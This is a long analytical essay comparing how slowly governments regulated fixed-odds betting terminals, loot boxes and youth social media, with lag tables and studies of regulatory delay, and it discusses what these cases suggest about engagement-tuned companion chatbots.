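# How quickly regulators respond to engagement-optimized consumer products, and what that means for AI companions and assistants

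## Engagement-optimized products and the ways governments respond to them

An engagement-optimized product is a consumer product whose makers tune its design, often by experiment, so that people spend more time on it, come back more often or pay more. Slot machines are the oldest example still in wide use. Loot boxes in video games and social media feeds are newer, and the chatbots that people now use for company or help share at least some of the same design techniques. Governments regulated the older products only after people had used them for years, and they have barely begun to regulate chatbots. The older cases therefore provide some evidence, though far from conclusive, about how long regulating chatbots will take, what might delay it and whether the rules will work.

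The makers of engagement-optimized products record what people do, change the product, and keep the change if use goes up. A product can be hard to put down without being engagement-optimized. A novel may keep a reader up until three in the morning, but the novelist never learns of it and can't revise the book before the next evening.

### Gambling machines and loot boxes

A slot machine pays out after an unpredictable number of plays. Psychologists call this a variable-ratio schedule of reinforcement. People who learn a behaviour under such a schedule repeat it often and are slow to give it up once the rewards stop.

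Modern slot machines add other features to the reward schedule. Barton, Yazdani and colleagues (2017) reviewed 51 studies of two of these features in *The Effect of Losses Disguised as Wins and Near Misses*. A near miss is a losing spin that looks almost like a win, such as when two jackpot symbols land on the line and the third stops just above it. Because software now decides where the reels stop, designers can make near misses happen far more often than they would by chance. A loss disguised as a win happens on machines with many lines, when the player gets back less than they bet but the machine still plays the lights and music of a win. For example, a player who bets 5 credits on each of 15 lines bets 75 in total, and if a few lines pay 30 credits, the player has lost 45.

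Nine of the studies found that near misses affected people's wish to play or their persistence, but most of the studies that looked at emotion found near misses less rewarding than wins, or even unpleasant. Disguised losses tended to make players overestimate how much they were winning. The findings do not all agree, and about seven in ten of the near-miss studies used a simulated machine rather than a real one.

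The gambling industry calls its target "time on device". After fifteen years of field research in Las Vegas, the anthropologist Natasha Dow Schüll described in *Addiction by Design* gamblers who play no longer to win but to stay in what they call the "machine zone", a trancelike state in which worries, other people and even their own bodies fade away. Michigan Public's *The surprising origin of 4 features that superglue kids* (2026) attributes the effect to four features: the player is alone, the game has no natural end, it is fast, and it keeps offering people almost what they want. To Schüll's surprise, the same four features began to appear in phone apps in the early 2010s.

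The fixed-odds betting terminal, or FOBT, is a touchscreen machine in British betting shops that offers roulette and similar games. In March 2016, Lord Clement-Jones told the House of Lords that a customer could bet up to £100 on each 20-second spin (Hansard, *Gambling (Categorisation and Use of B2 Gaming Machines) Bill*, 2016). The Gambling Commission's *B2 gaming machines* now lists a maximum stake of £2 and a maximum prize of £500. FOBTs fit the definition of an engagement-optimized product a little loosely, because their hold on customers may have been partly accidental. A contributor to The Conversation who had long argued for lower stakes recalled that the terminals' profits surprised some bookmakers.

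A loot box is a randomized reward in a video game, which players often buy with real money. *Loot boxes are again linked to problem gambling* gives the example of *Counter-Strike: Global Offensive*, where players pay to open a sealed weapon case without knowing what is inside. The case may contain a common, ugly item or the Dragon Lore, a decorative gun finish that resells for more than $4,000. *Associations between alcohol consumption and spending on gambling like mechanisms* points out that loot boxes use the same reward schedule as slot machines. Designers often make the best items the rarest, with odds that can fall below 1%, and opening fifty boxes does not improve a player's odds on the next one.

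### Feeds and notifications

A social media feed is the stream of posts and videos an app shows when a user opens it. Many feeds once showed posts in chronological order. Most large platforms now rank posts by predicted engagement; Instagram and Twitter switched in 2016 and Reddit in 2021, according to *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (2024).

The method is simple in outline. As *Bonsai* (2025) explains, a platform trains models to estimate how likely a given user is to click on, watch or comment on each candidate post. It then multiplies each estimate by a weight and adds up the results, something like

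score = w₁ × P(click) + w₂ × P(comment) + w₃ × P(watch to the end)

and the post with the highest score goes to the top. A real formula can have hundreds of further terms. The company's aims enter through the weights. Platforms often look for the weights that will keep people using the app over the long run, which is a hard statistical problem with no agreed solution.

Companies evaluate changes with A/B tests, which compare a random sample of users given the new version with another sample left on the old one. Some of these tests show how much ranking increases use. When Facebook gave some users a partly chronological feed, their time on the site was down 3% after ten days and still falling when the test ended. In tests in 2020, the drop averaged 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram over three months. Twitter kept one group of users on a chronological timeline long-term, and in November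 2021 they were seeing about 38% fewer posts a day. These results don't measure harm, since people may stay longer with a ranked feed because it is better. Much of the dispute over regulation is about how often that is the case.

Companies tune notifications in the same way. In *HGenPush* (2026), engineers at the Chinese video company Kuaishou report that the first version of a new system for choosing push notifications raised the number of daily users by 0.126% and time in the app by 0.095%. Detecting effects this small takes very large experiments, but a company that runs such experiments all year can accumulate many of them. Tuning can also reduce the number of notifications. In *Should I send this notification?* (2022), engineers at Twitter found that a system that considered users' long-term behaviour could send significantly fewer notifications, and people opened a much larger share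 of them.

### Companion chatbots and general assistants

A companion chatbot is an AI system that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. On well-known companion products such as Character.ai, Replika and Chai, the user typically chooses or writes a character, with a name and a personality, and talks to it. A general assistant, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, answers questions and does work. The distinction matters to developers. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026), a paper on social chatbots developed at Meta, contrasts the assistant's aim of being an all-knowing oracle with the social chatbot's aim of engaging, human-like talk. The distinction matters less to users, some of whom confide in assistants, and legal definitions of a companion often cover both.

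Nie and colleagues describe the tuning with unusual openness. Annotators pick the more engaging of two replies, and engineers use their choices to train a reward model, a program that scores any reply. Other models, trained on data from real users, predict whether someone will give a thumbs-up or write again within ten minutes. The engineers use the scores to select training examples, and the annotators' preferences also guide a round of reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring replies more likely. Meta then runs a seven-day A/B test on the public. Seven of the eight models it released this way raised engagement, with the largest gains being 8.8% in how regularly people used the chatbots and 19.4% in how much they used them. The eighth did badly because the engineers had optimized too heavily for the reward model's scores. Three years earlier, the company behind Chai reported in *Rewarding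 Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (2023) that a related method had raised user retention by over 30%. Personas also encourage people to return by giving them someone in particular to come back to, and a memory of past conversations makes the next one more personal and switching to a rival harder. General assistants also learn from human approval, though people are supposed to approve answers for being useful, and many assistants now have a memory and an adjustable personality.

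### From harm to changed exposure

A complete government response to a harmful product passes through seven steps: people are harmed; someone produces evidence of the harm; the public notices; a coalition forms in favor of a rule; a legislature, agency or court produces a legal instrument; officials enforce it; and people's exposure to the harmful feature falls. Real cases are less orderly. A scandal can put a product on the agenda before there is much research, and a court case may uncover evidence that a legislature lacked.

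The process can stall at any stage. Harm may go unnoticed when people use a terminal or phone alone. Gathering evidence is difficult when the company holds the data. The contributor to The Conversation complained that the British gambling industry both funded research and could control access to data, and that the demand for proof that fixed-odds betting terminals (FOBTs) "cause" problem gambling had delayed the lower stake by five years. That is a campaigner's estimate, but the difficulty is general. Even estimates of how common loot boxes are differ widely. *Better than industry self-regulation* cites a figure of 2–3% of console and PC games, from the European age-rating body, and an academic estimate of 36% for the most-played games on Steam. Part of that gap comes from counting different sets of games, so each side can keep using its own figure.

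Public attention fades unless something renews it. Often that is a trigger event, meaning a death, leak, scandal or verdict after which official action visibly speeds up. Coalitions are hard to build because the people harmed are scattered and often ashamed, while the firms that profit are few and know each other.

Governments take time to act even after they have made a decision. British ministers announced the £2 limit in May 2018 and, according to UK Parliament's *Parliamentary Debate*, laid the regulations before the House on 15 November. Enforcement adds further delays. In February 2026 the European Commission issued a preliminary finding that TikTok's infinite scroll and other features breached the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. Because the finding is preliminary, it does not oblige TikTok to change its feed, though the company could be fined up to 6% of its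 parent company's worldwide turnover. Stokel-Walker (2026) reported in *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* that TikTok called the finding "categorically false" and promised to fight it by every available means.

Even if all the other steps succeed, the last can fail through substitution, when users or companies move from the restricted product to a similar unrestricted one. The Gambling Commission allows an FOBT to offer games from other categories, so a player who tires of the restricted roulette can switch to another game on the same terminal.

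### Three lags

Three measurements make it possible to compare this sequence across products. Each is taken separately for each market, so a rule in Belgium does not end the period being measured in Britain.

- *Launch lag* is the time from a product's arrival on a market to the first binding rule aimed at its harm there.
- *Evidence lag* is the time from the first credible study or official statement of harm to the first binding rule.
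- *Effective lag* is the time from launch until exposure to the harmful feature measurably falls. It may never end.

A binding rule here means a law, regulation, court order or enforceable settlement. Voluntary codes and ministers' announcements do not count.

Launch lag is the easiest to measure but the least fair, since it holds governments responsible for years in which nobody could have known much. Its starting point can also be unclear. FOBTs appeared in Britain around 2000, but a tax change in 2001 made virtual roulette possible, and the lag could be measured from either date. Evidence lag is fairer but depends on which study counts as credible, which the industry and its critics usually dispute. It can also be negative, if a government acts before anyone has published a decent study. Effective lag is the one that matters to users. It isn't always longer than launch lag, because a company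 might drop a feature before any law requires it to.

### The Collingridge dilemma and the pacing problem

Some reasons to expect long lags apply to governments in general. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, gave one in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). He argued that people can avoid a technology's harmful effects only if they know that it has or will have them and are able to change it. Early on they lack this knowledge, and "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Croy, *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, 1996). His example was the car, which was easy to change in 1908, when nobody could foresee smog or leaded petrol. Everyone now knows about the smog, but the car is hard to change because whole cities depend on it.

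Collingridge argued that technologies become hard to control through entrenchment, as other technologies grow up around them and have to change when they do. *Social Control of Technological Risks* adds that groups with an interest in keeping a technology also form around it. For engagement-optimized products, these groups probably matter more. Facebook gave some of its users a different feed without much technical difficulty, and changing a stake limit means changing a single number. The difficulty is losing a fifth of people's time, which affects everyone whose income depends on it.

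Collingridge had little hope of better prediction, so he recommended decisions that are easy to correct, meaning that people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply and undo it at small expense. His other remedies included keeping several technical options open and managing entrenchment as it happens. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, complain that people who cite the dilemma seldom engage with the rest of his argument. Croy objects that ease of correction costs money, and that without some ability to predict, nobody can tell how much to spend on it. He also argues that prediction comes in degrees. Nobody could forecast the effects of the car in 1908, but forecasting those of the electric car in 1990 was much easier.

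Croy's last point is persuasive here. When regulators first encountered loot boxes, they could draw on decades of research into the reward schedules loot boxes use, and regulators looking at companion chatbots can draw on the precedents of slot machines and feeds. Neither precedent covers a product that converses with users and remembers them.

The pacing problem is the worry that technology changes faster than the law and ethics meant to govern it. The phrase is the subtitle of *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight*, a volume of essays edited by Marchant, Allenby and Herkert (2011). Andrew Askland's introduction takes privacy as an example. Drafters write a rule for the technology as it exists at the time, and the technology then changes until the wording no longer fits. Some products end up under obsolete rules and others under none. Askland considers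 whether people should simply accept the gap and concludes that the drawbacks of doing so are too great.

Collingridge's dilemma can apply even to a slot machine that never changes, but the pacing problem arises only when a product keeps changing, as chatbots do. Meta released its eight social models in the nine months from August 2024 to April 2025. British ministers had taken six months just to turn a decision they had already announced into draft regulations.

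### Three positions

Neither idea settles how governments actually behave, and people who look at the same history come away with quite different expectations.

One view is that society corrects such harms well enough through *societal self-correction*, in which research, the press, courts, markets and legislatures reduce a product's harm in the ordinary course of their work, without special measures taken in advance. This view is compatible with long lags, because part of a lag is time spent learning, and parents, journalists and competitors may already be reducing the harm while parliament debates. Evidence that exposure falls before the damage has grown large, and that rules hold once they are in force, would support this view.

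Others think the correction comes too late or is too weak. They would point to long evidence lags, in which officials knew of the harm but did not act, and to rules that led people to switch to a slightly different product without changing their behavior much. If that is the usual pattern, waiting for the ordinary process to regulate AI companions means accepting much harm in the meantime, perhaps to children who will have grown up before there is a rule.

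Others argue that governments overreact. Legislators, they say, respond faster to a frightening story than to a careful study, and the resulting rule may take something enjoyable or useful away from millions of people while protecting few or none. Rules that came before the evidence of harm would support this view, as would harms that turn out to be smaller when researchers measure them properly.

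These positions conflict less than the people who hold them tend to think. One could be right about slot machines and another about social media. A government can also respond to the same product both too late and too harshly, for example by ignoring it for fifteen years and then hastily banning it.

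## How many years regulation took for gambling machines, loot boxes and youth social media

Britain took about 20 years to cut the stakes on fixed-odds betting terminals. Belgium acted against loot boxes about nine years after they reached Europe, and Britain still has no law aimed at them. Australia barred under-16s from social media about 15 years after Instagram appeared. These figures all depend on the start date and the regulation chosen, and a different choice can change them by ten years or more.

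### Fixed-odds betting terminals in Britain

Bookmakers brought the first fixed-odds betting terminals into their shops in 1999, according to Racing Post's *FOBTs* (other accounts say 2000). No rule limited how many they could install. Customers could bet on simulated horse races and penalty shoot-outs as well as roulette. *The Relationship Between the Regulatory Environment Governing Commercial Gambling and the Shape* (Miers, 2013) explains that roulette terminals spread after 2001, when the government replaced its betting duty with a tax on gross profits and suppliers wrote new software.

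In January 2003 the government expressed concern about the "increasing installation" of the terminals. The Gaming Board, then the regulator, worried about problem gambling and thought the terminals were effectively gaming machines, but it wasn't clear that they were gaming machines under the law. A random number generator elsewhere decided where the ball landed, so a bookmaker could argue that the machine in the shop supplied no element of chance. The Board and the bookmakers settled their lawsuit that November with a code of practice that limited shops to four machines each, stakes to £100 and prizes to £500, and slowed the games down. Tessa Jowell, the culture secretary, said the terminals were "on probation".

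The probation lasted more than 15 years. The Gambling Act 2005 put the terminals in their own legal category and gave ministers the power to set their stakes, but the maximum was still £100 when the Act took full effect in 2007. A review in 2013 left it unchanged. In April 2014 the minister Helen Grant announced that customers staking more than £50 would have to use an account or pay over the counter, and that rule started in 2015. The government opened another review in October 2016 and published its recommendations a year later, after a snap election had delayed it by several months.

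Ministers announced the £2 limit on 17 May 2018 but gave no starting date (House of Commons, *Gaming Machines*, 2018). They wanted to give betting shops enough time to make the technical changes, according to Pinsent Masons' *Curbs to be placed on stakes at fixed odds betting terminals*. Ministers made the regulations on 20 December, setting the start for 1 April 2019 (UK Government, *The Gaming Machine (Miscellaneous Amendments and Revocation) Regulations 2018*, 2018).

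The delay was about 20 years if counted from 1999 to 2019, or 16 years and three months if counted from January 2003 to April 2019. Reviewing the stake and putting the cut into law took only the last two and a half years, so slow procedure explains little of the delay. For most of the period, ministers either weren't considering a lower stake or had considered one and rejected it.

The 20-year figure measures the time until the rule campaigners wanted, which was not the first binding rule. Other start and end points give very different figures.

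| Counting from | Code of practice, 2003 | Gambling Act in force, 2007 | £50 rule, 2015 | £2 limit, 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival, 1999 | 4 years | 8 years | 16 years | 20 years |
| Tax change, 2001 | 2 years | 6 years | 14 years | 18 years |
| Official concern, January 2003 | 10 months | under 5 years | 12 years | 16 years |

The code was voluntary, so it was not a binding rule, although a lenient reader might call it an enforceable settlement because it ended a lawsuit. The 2007 date is also hard to accept, because the Act kept the stake that bookmakers had already agreed to. The £50 rule is the strongest candidate for the first binding rule aimed at the harm, which makes the launch lag 16 years, but customers could still bet £100 a spin by opening an account.

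Britain had moved faster in the 1960s. According to Miers, a 1960 law meant mainly to permit betting away from racecourses unintentionally let slot machines and casinos multiply. Eight years later, Parliament brought them under control with the Gaming Act 1968 and created a regulator with unusually wide powers.

### Loot boxes

Loot boxes have no single launch date. The Japanese version of the online game *MapleStory* sold tickets for random prizes in 2004, the Chinese game *ZT Online* was selling treasure boxes by 2007, and the football series *FIFA* introduced packs of random players in 2009. These dates are reasonable points to start counting from for Japan, China and everywhere else, though few people outside the industry noticed loot boxes until much later.

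Japan acted first, in May 2012, when its Consumer Affairs Agency announced that "complete gacha" broke existing consumer law. In complete gacha, players had to collect a whole set of random items to receive a rare one. The ban took effect that July, eight years after the *MapleStory* tickets, but other sales of random items remained legal. Complete gacha had been popular for only a few years, so the lag for that design was much shorter.

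In May 2017, China began requiring game companies to publish their loot box odds, about ten years after *ZT Online*. According to the law firm Winston & Strawn, companies there must also limit how many loot boxes a player can buy in a day and improve the odds of a rare item as the player buys more.

In April 2018 Belgium's gambling regulator found that loot boxes in *FIFA 18*, *Overwatch* and *Counter-Strike: Global Offensive* were games of chance under the country's 1999 gambling act. This was nine years after the first *FIFA* packs but only two after the release of *Overwatch*. The act predated all three games, so the delay was in applying existing law rather than passing a new one.

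The Dutch regulator reached a similar conclusion the same month and later fined Electronic Arts, the publisher of *FIFA*, €10 million. In March 2022 the country's highest administrative court annulled the fine, so the regulatory lag, which had seemed to end after nine years, continued.

Britain decided in July 2022 not to extend its gambling law to loot boxes and asked the industry to protect players instead. Osborne Clarke's *Games and interactive entertainment* notes that the Advertising Standards Authority has since ruled that app store listings must disclose loot boxes. The Authority is a self-regulatory body, and disclosure doesn't stop anyone from buying. Australia has required new games with paid loot boxes to carry at least an M rating since September 2024. Publishers must comply, but the M rating is only advice that a game is unsuitable for children under 15, and shops may still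 sell these games to them.

Brazil went further in September 2025, when its president signed a law that bans loot boxes in games that children are likely to play. Companies can also no longer rely on users to state their own age (PC Gamer, *Brazil's president has signed a ban on selling loot boxes to minors*). The law took effect in March 2026 (Taran, 2026, *Brazilians under 18 are banned from playing games that contain loot boxes*), 17 years after the first *FIFA* packs.

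The European Union had only a proposal by late 2026. The Digital Fairness Act, which the European Commission published on 11 November, would ban loot boxes for minors (Stanciuc, 2026, *Digital Fairness Act*). The European Parliament and the member states have yet to take positions on it. In July, The Star's *Video games in Europe face new restrictions on age, ‘loot boxes’* (2026) reported that it was expected to pass in 2027. If it does, it would probably apply from 2028, 19 years after the *FIFA* packs, because it would take effect 12 months after entering into force (EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, 2026, *The Digital Fairness Act*). In June 2026, the European age-rating body, PEGI, began rating games with loot boxes as unsuitable for under-16s.

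In the United States, a 2019 Senate bill to ban loot boxes in children's games stalled in committee. Osborne Clarke mentions more recent lawsuits in New York and Washington against Valve, the maker of *Counter-Strike*, but these would count as binding rules only if they ended in a court order or an enforceable settlement. The maker of *Genshin Impact* reached such a settlement with the Federal Trade Commission in January 2025, agreeing to stop selling loot boxes to under-16s without a parent's consent. The settlement binds only that company, so it seems fairer to treat the American lag as unfinished for the market as a whole.

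### Social media for the young

Instagram launched in October 2010. In 2011 the American Academy of Pediatrics, a professional body, warned about what it called "Facebook depression". Official warnings came later and were more cautious. In February 2019 the UK's chief medical officers said that research had not shown social media to cause mental health problems, but they advised parents to take precautions. The US Surgeon General said in a May 2023 advisory that nobody could yet conclude that social media was sufficiently safe for children.

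Australia passed its minimum-age law in November 2024, and the law took effect on 10 December 2025. The launch lag is 15 years and two months. The evidence lag is more than 14 years if counted from the pediatricians' warning, nearly seven years from the British medical officers' advice, and two years and seven months from the Surgeon General's advisory.

Britain had binding rules before Australia did, but they didn't include a ban. A statutory code on children's data, which discourages designs that push children to share more data, came fully into force in September 2021. The child-safety duties of the Online Safety Act followed in July 2025, almost 15 years after Instagram's launch. In July 2026, The Star still described a ban for under-16s as a proposal. By September, LaCasse's *European Commission unveils EU KIDS Act* described it as announced.

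A US federal law restricting the collection of data from under-13s took effect in 2000, which would give Instagram a regulatory lag of minus ten years. But Congress wrote that law to protect privacy, long before ranked feeds existed. State legislatures have since targeted the harm more directly. Utah passed restrictions in 2023 and rewrote them in 2024, but a federal judge blocked the new version before it took effect. Virginia passed a default limit of one hour a day for under-16s, starting on 1 January 2026, and the industry group NetChoice sued to stop it before that date. The date a US legislature passes a rule is therefore a poor guide to when companies have to follow it.

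The EU already forbids platforms to show minors advertising based on profiling. The rule has applied in full since February 2024, though small companies are exempt. In September 2026 the Commission proposed the much stricter EU KIDS Act. It would bar children under 13 from social media and let those between 13 and 15 use only "mini accounts" tied to a parent's, for at most an hour a day (Smalley, 2026, *European Commission set to push social media restrictions, safety requirements into law*). This proposal too needs the agreement of the Parliament and the member states.

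### The lags compared

The table below rounds completed lags to the nearest year. A plus sign marks a lag that was still ongoing in December 2026. For loot boxes, the evidence lag in Japan, China and Belgium starts with the regulator's own announcement, and elsewhere it starts with the Belgian finding of April 2018. For social media, it starts with the British medical officers' advice of February 2019.

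| Product and place | Launch | Binding rule | Launch lag | Evidence lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FOBTs, Britain | 1999 | £50 rule, 2015 | 16 | 12 |
| | | £2 limit, 2019 | 20 | 16 |
| Loot boxes, Japan | 2004 | Ban on one type, 2012 | 8 | under 1 |
| Loot boxes, China | 2007 | Published odds, 2017 | 10 | under 1 |
| Loot boxes, Belgium | 2009 | Gambling law applied, 2018 | 9 | under 1 |
| Loot boxes, Netherlands | 2009 | Fine annulled, 2022 | 17+ | 8+ |
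| Loot boxes, Britain | 2009 | None | 17+ | 8+ |
| Loot boxes, United States | 2009 | One company's settlement, 2025 | 17+ | 8+ |
| Loot boxes, Australia | 2009 | Minimum rating, 2024 | 15 | 6 |
| Loot boxes, Brazil | 2009 | Ban for minors, 2026 | 17 | 8 |
| Loot boxes, EU | 2009 | Proposal only | 17+ | 8+ |
| Social media, Australia | 2010 | Minimum age, 2025 | 15 | 7 |
| Social media, Britain | 2010 | Child-safety duties, 2025 | 15 | 6 |
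| Social media, Virginia | 2010 | Time limit, 2026, contested in court | 15 | 7 |
| Social media, EU | 2010 | Advertising rule, 2024 | 13 | 5 |

The effective lag is easy to state only for the betting terminals. Bennett School's *More troubles for the High Street* (2019), published the day after the £2 limit began, described the cut as already in place across the country. Exposure to £100 spins in betting shops therefore ended about 20 years after the terminals arrived. Other rules may have had little effect even once in force. PC Gamer writes that Belgium's loot box ban has had "varying degrees of success", so the effective lag there may not have fully ended.

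The evidence lags are less reliable than the launch lags. The count often begins with an official statement, so a government can shorten its own evidence lag by saying nothing. Japan, China and Belgium look very fast in the table partly because their regulators announced the problem and the remedy at almost the same time. If Japan's 2012 announcement counted as the first official warning for every country, the evidence lag would be six years for Belgium and nearly 14 for Brazil. The British evidence lag for betting terminals may be too long, because it starts from a concern in January 2003 about the number of machines, which was not based on any measurement of harm.

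The lag also depends on which launch date is used. Australia's is 19 years counting from 2006, when Facebook opened to the general public, but nine counting from 2016, when Instagram began ranking its feed. More precise dates won't settle which to use, because the choice depends on what the harm is thought to be. Anyone who blames the ranking rather than the photographs should count from 2016. A parent who thinks any public account is bad for a twelve-year-old might start even earlier than 2006.

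### Products without a rule

This section includes these three products because governments eventually regulated them, or at least tried to, so it can't show how often regulation never arrives. It leaves out products that hurt people for decades without ever being regulated, and including them would make governments look slower. It also omits products that improved or went out of fashion before a government needed to act, which would make society look better at correcting itself. Quick overreactions are also easy to leave out, such as New York City's 1942 ban on pinball as a form of gambling, which lasted until 1976.

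Unfinished lags cause a related problem, and the loot-box figures show its size. Among the eight countries in the table, leaving out the EU so as not to count its members twice, five have a finished launch lag:

8, 9, 10, 15, 17

The median is 10 years. But the Netherlands, Britain and the United States have each gone more than 17 years without a general rule, and they belong in the calculation:

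8, 9, 10, 15, 17, 17+, 17+, 17+

The median is now 16 years. It doesn't depend on when the last three lags end, because they are already longer than the others. Many other countries also have no rule, and adding two of them would push the median past 17 years, to a value that can't be calculated yet. The finished cases alone therefore make regulation look much faster than it is, since they come mostly from countries that regulated quickly.

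### Systematic studies of delay

*Late lessons from early warnings* (Harremoës, Gee and colleagues, 2001), from the EU's European Environment Agency, is the best-known attempt to study late regulation across many products. It contains 14 histories, written by experts, of hazards such as asbestos and the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer. The editors asked each expert to date the early warnings, describe how people used or ignored them, and set out the costs and benefits of what followed. The first clear warning about asbestos dates from 1898. Britain first regulated asbestos in 1931 and banned it completely in 1999, so the evidence lag is 33 or 101 years, depending on which rule one counts. According to the preface, a lack of political will seems to have mattered even more in these histories than a lack of trusted information.

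The second volume of the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings*, published in 2013, adds a reason for delay that applies to any product that changes quickly. By the time researchers confirm a harm, the technology has often changed, and people assume that the new version is safe. *Late lessons from early warnings* also describes how known harms tend to grow. Doctors first linked asbestos to scarring of the lungs, and decades later researchers found that it also caused lung cancer and then mesothelioma, another cancer.

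The editors and their advisers picked the case histories in these volumes rather than sampling them. Most are "false negatives", in which warnings existed and nobody acted, according to the introduction to the second volume, the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013). An average lag calculated from these cases would therefore mean little.

The agency also tried to check for the opposite error, regulating when there was no real risk. Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, collected 88 cases that critics had called needless regulation and compared each with the current science. They counted a case as a false alarm only if a government had acted and there was later at least "high confidence" that the suspected risk did not exist. Four cases met this standard, including the American swine flu vaccinations of 1976 and the restrictions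 on saccharin. About a third of the 88 turned out to be real risks, and the science was still unsettled for another third.

Hansen and Tickner conclude that false alarms are rare, partly because they don't count any unsettled case as a false alarm. Even if all the unsettled cases proved harmless, though, false alarms would make up less than two-fifths of the list. A more serious limitation is that the list includes only regulations that critics complained about, so it can show that critics of regulation often pick bad examples but not how often governments overreact.

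Regulatory delay is better measured for medicines. *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions* (Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson, 2016) covers drugs that regulators or manufacturers withdrew because of side effects, identified from official databases and the medical literature. It lists the year of each drug's launch, the first report of the side effect and the first withdrawal in any country. The median time to withdrawal was 18 years from launch and six years from the first report. For drugs launched after 1960, the medians were ten years and three years.

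This resembles the record for engagement-optimized products more than one might expect. Drug regulators have standing powers to remove a product and systems for collecting reports of harm, which gambling and media regulators mostly lack. But the comparison is a little unfair to drug regulators, because withdrawal is their most drastic step and they may have added a warning to the label years before. They also often withdrew drugs on weak evidence, with case reports the best available in 71% of withdrawals.

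The improvement after 1960 is less certain than it looks. The study covered withdrawals up to 2014, so a drug launched in 2000 was included only if it was withdrawn within 14 years, while a drug launched in 1950 had over 60 years to qualify. Recent drugs would therefore show shorter lags even if regulators had not become faster. Earlier reports of side effects did help because the process began sooner, but Onakpoya and colleagues found that regulators still took about as long to act on them.

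### Differences between countries

Countries often disagree even about dangerous drugs. Of the 462 products, 179 were withdrawn in just one country and only 43 worldwide. Belgium, the Netherlands and Britain also disagreed about loot boxes, although publishers sold much the same games in each country and all three governments could read the same research. Belgium applied its gambling law to loot boxes in 2018, a Dutch court decided that Dutch law did not cover them, and British ministers chose not to change their law. The wording of older laws and the preferences of ministers explain these outcomes much better than differences in evidence do.

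Other countries were slow to follow Belgium on loot boxes. Australia's rating came six years later and Brazil's ban nearly eight. Social media bans seem to be spreading faster. By September 2026, less than two years after Australia passed its law, Smalley listed Spain, France, China, Turkey and the UK among the countries that had adopted or planned similar bans. Some of them had been considering restrictions before Australia acted, so imitation is only part of the explanation. But a government that copies a law can skip much of the design work and can see whether companies comply with the original or leave the country.

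Governments watch each other, so the rows of the table are not independent observations. If five countries each have a lag of about 15 years, one may have decided slowly and the other four quickly copied it. For a new product, it is therefore worth estimating separately how long the first country takes to act and how long the others take to follow. Japan introduced the first rule on loot boxes eight years after they appeared, and 14 years after that rule, most of the countries considered here still had not banned selling them to children.

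## What researchers could show about harm when governments decided

Japan, Australia and Britain each restricted a product without proof that it caused the harm attributed to it. Japan banned complete gacha six years before anyone published a large survey linking loot boxes to gambling problems. When Australia barred under-16s from social media, researchers had published hundreds of studies and still disagreed about what they meant. When Britain cut the maximum stake on betting terminals, it knew a great deal about the bets but much less about the people placing them.

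### Surveys of British gamblers

Britain's national figures on problem gambling came from household surveys. NatCen's *British gambling prevalence survey 2010* was the third in a series, after those in 1999 and 2007. Interviewers asked a random sample of people which kinds of gambling they had tried in the past year and gave them a short test for problem gambling. The Problem Gambling Severity Index, a common test, has nine questions, such as how often someone has bet more than they could afford to lose. Each answer scores from 0 to 3, and a total of 8 or more counts as problem gambling. Funding for the series then ended, and the questions moved to general health surveys, where people answered them on paper and fewer replied.

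Tracey Crouch, the minister who announced the £2 stake, gave the latest survey results in *Tracey Crouch's statement on the Government Response to the Consultation* (2018). Of the people who played machines in betting shops, 11.5% were problem gamblers and another 32% were at some risk. In England, 13.6% were problem gamblers, the highest rate for any kind of gambling. But Crouch acknowledged that the overall rate of problem gambling had not changed since the Gambling Act 2005.

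The lack of a measured rise in the national rate of problem gambling doesn't show that the terminals were harmless, partly because the surveys could easily have missed a rise. The 2010 survey interviewed 7,756 people. At a rate of just under 1%, about 70 of them would be problem gamblers, so a 10% increase would add only seven people.

A harder problem is that people who already have a gambling problem tend to try every kind of gambling, including the terminals. *Causal inference methods in gambling research* (James, Kim and colleagues, 2023) describes two attempts to deal with this before the stake cut. Using the 2007 survey, LaPlante and colleagues compared people who took part in the same number of gambling activities and found that only the terminals were still associated with problem gambling. The Gambling Commission had the analysis repeated on later surveys, but the results varied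 and no activity clearly stood out, so ministers could have found a study to support either side.

James and colleagues later used a better method on nine surveys from 2007 to 2018, matching people who took part in an activity with people who did not but were similar in age, sex, income, education and a few other respects. Online gambling and slot machines, a group that included the terminals, were much more strongly linked to problem gambling than lotteries were. This makes it less likely that the players' circumstances explain the whole link, but it doesn't rule out differences the surveys never measured, such as impulsiveness.

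The University of Birmingham, whose researchers worked on the prevalence surveys, says the surveys showed how addictive the terminals were and led to the stake cut. Their role in the stake cut is plausible, since Crouch relied on survey figures in Parliament. The claim about addictiveness goes too far, because a survey taken at one moment can show that many players have problems but not how they got them.

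### What the terminals recorded

Every betting-shop terminal sent a record of each bet to a server, but outside researchers saw little of this data until 2014, about 15 years after the terminals arrived in the shops. That year the Responsible Gambling Trust, an industry-funded charity, published a set of studies that had taken ten months. According to SBC News' *FOBT research claims it is possible to distinguish between problem and non-problem* (2014), the charity's chief executive said there had been "no credible research" on machines in betting shops before then.

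Five bookmakers gave researchers data on 6.7 billion bets from September 2013 to June 2014. Significance's *What the data from gambling machines tells us about betting behaviour* explains how the researchers divided the bets into about 178 million sessions, using clues such as a machine standing idle with a zero balance. The average session lasted 11 minutes and cost the player £7. Only 3% of sessions, nearly five million in ten months, included a £100 bet.

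The largest loss in the records was over £13,000 and took the player more than seven hours, a much slower rate than the £18,000 an hour that campaigners often said a player could lose. Their figure was the total staked in an hour at £100 a spin, with one spin every 20 seconds, and a player would lose all of it only by losing all 180 spins. The machines returned about 97% of stakes over the long run, so the average loss at that pace would be about £540 an hour.

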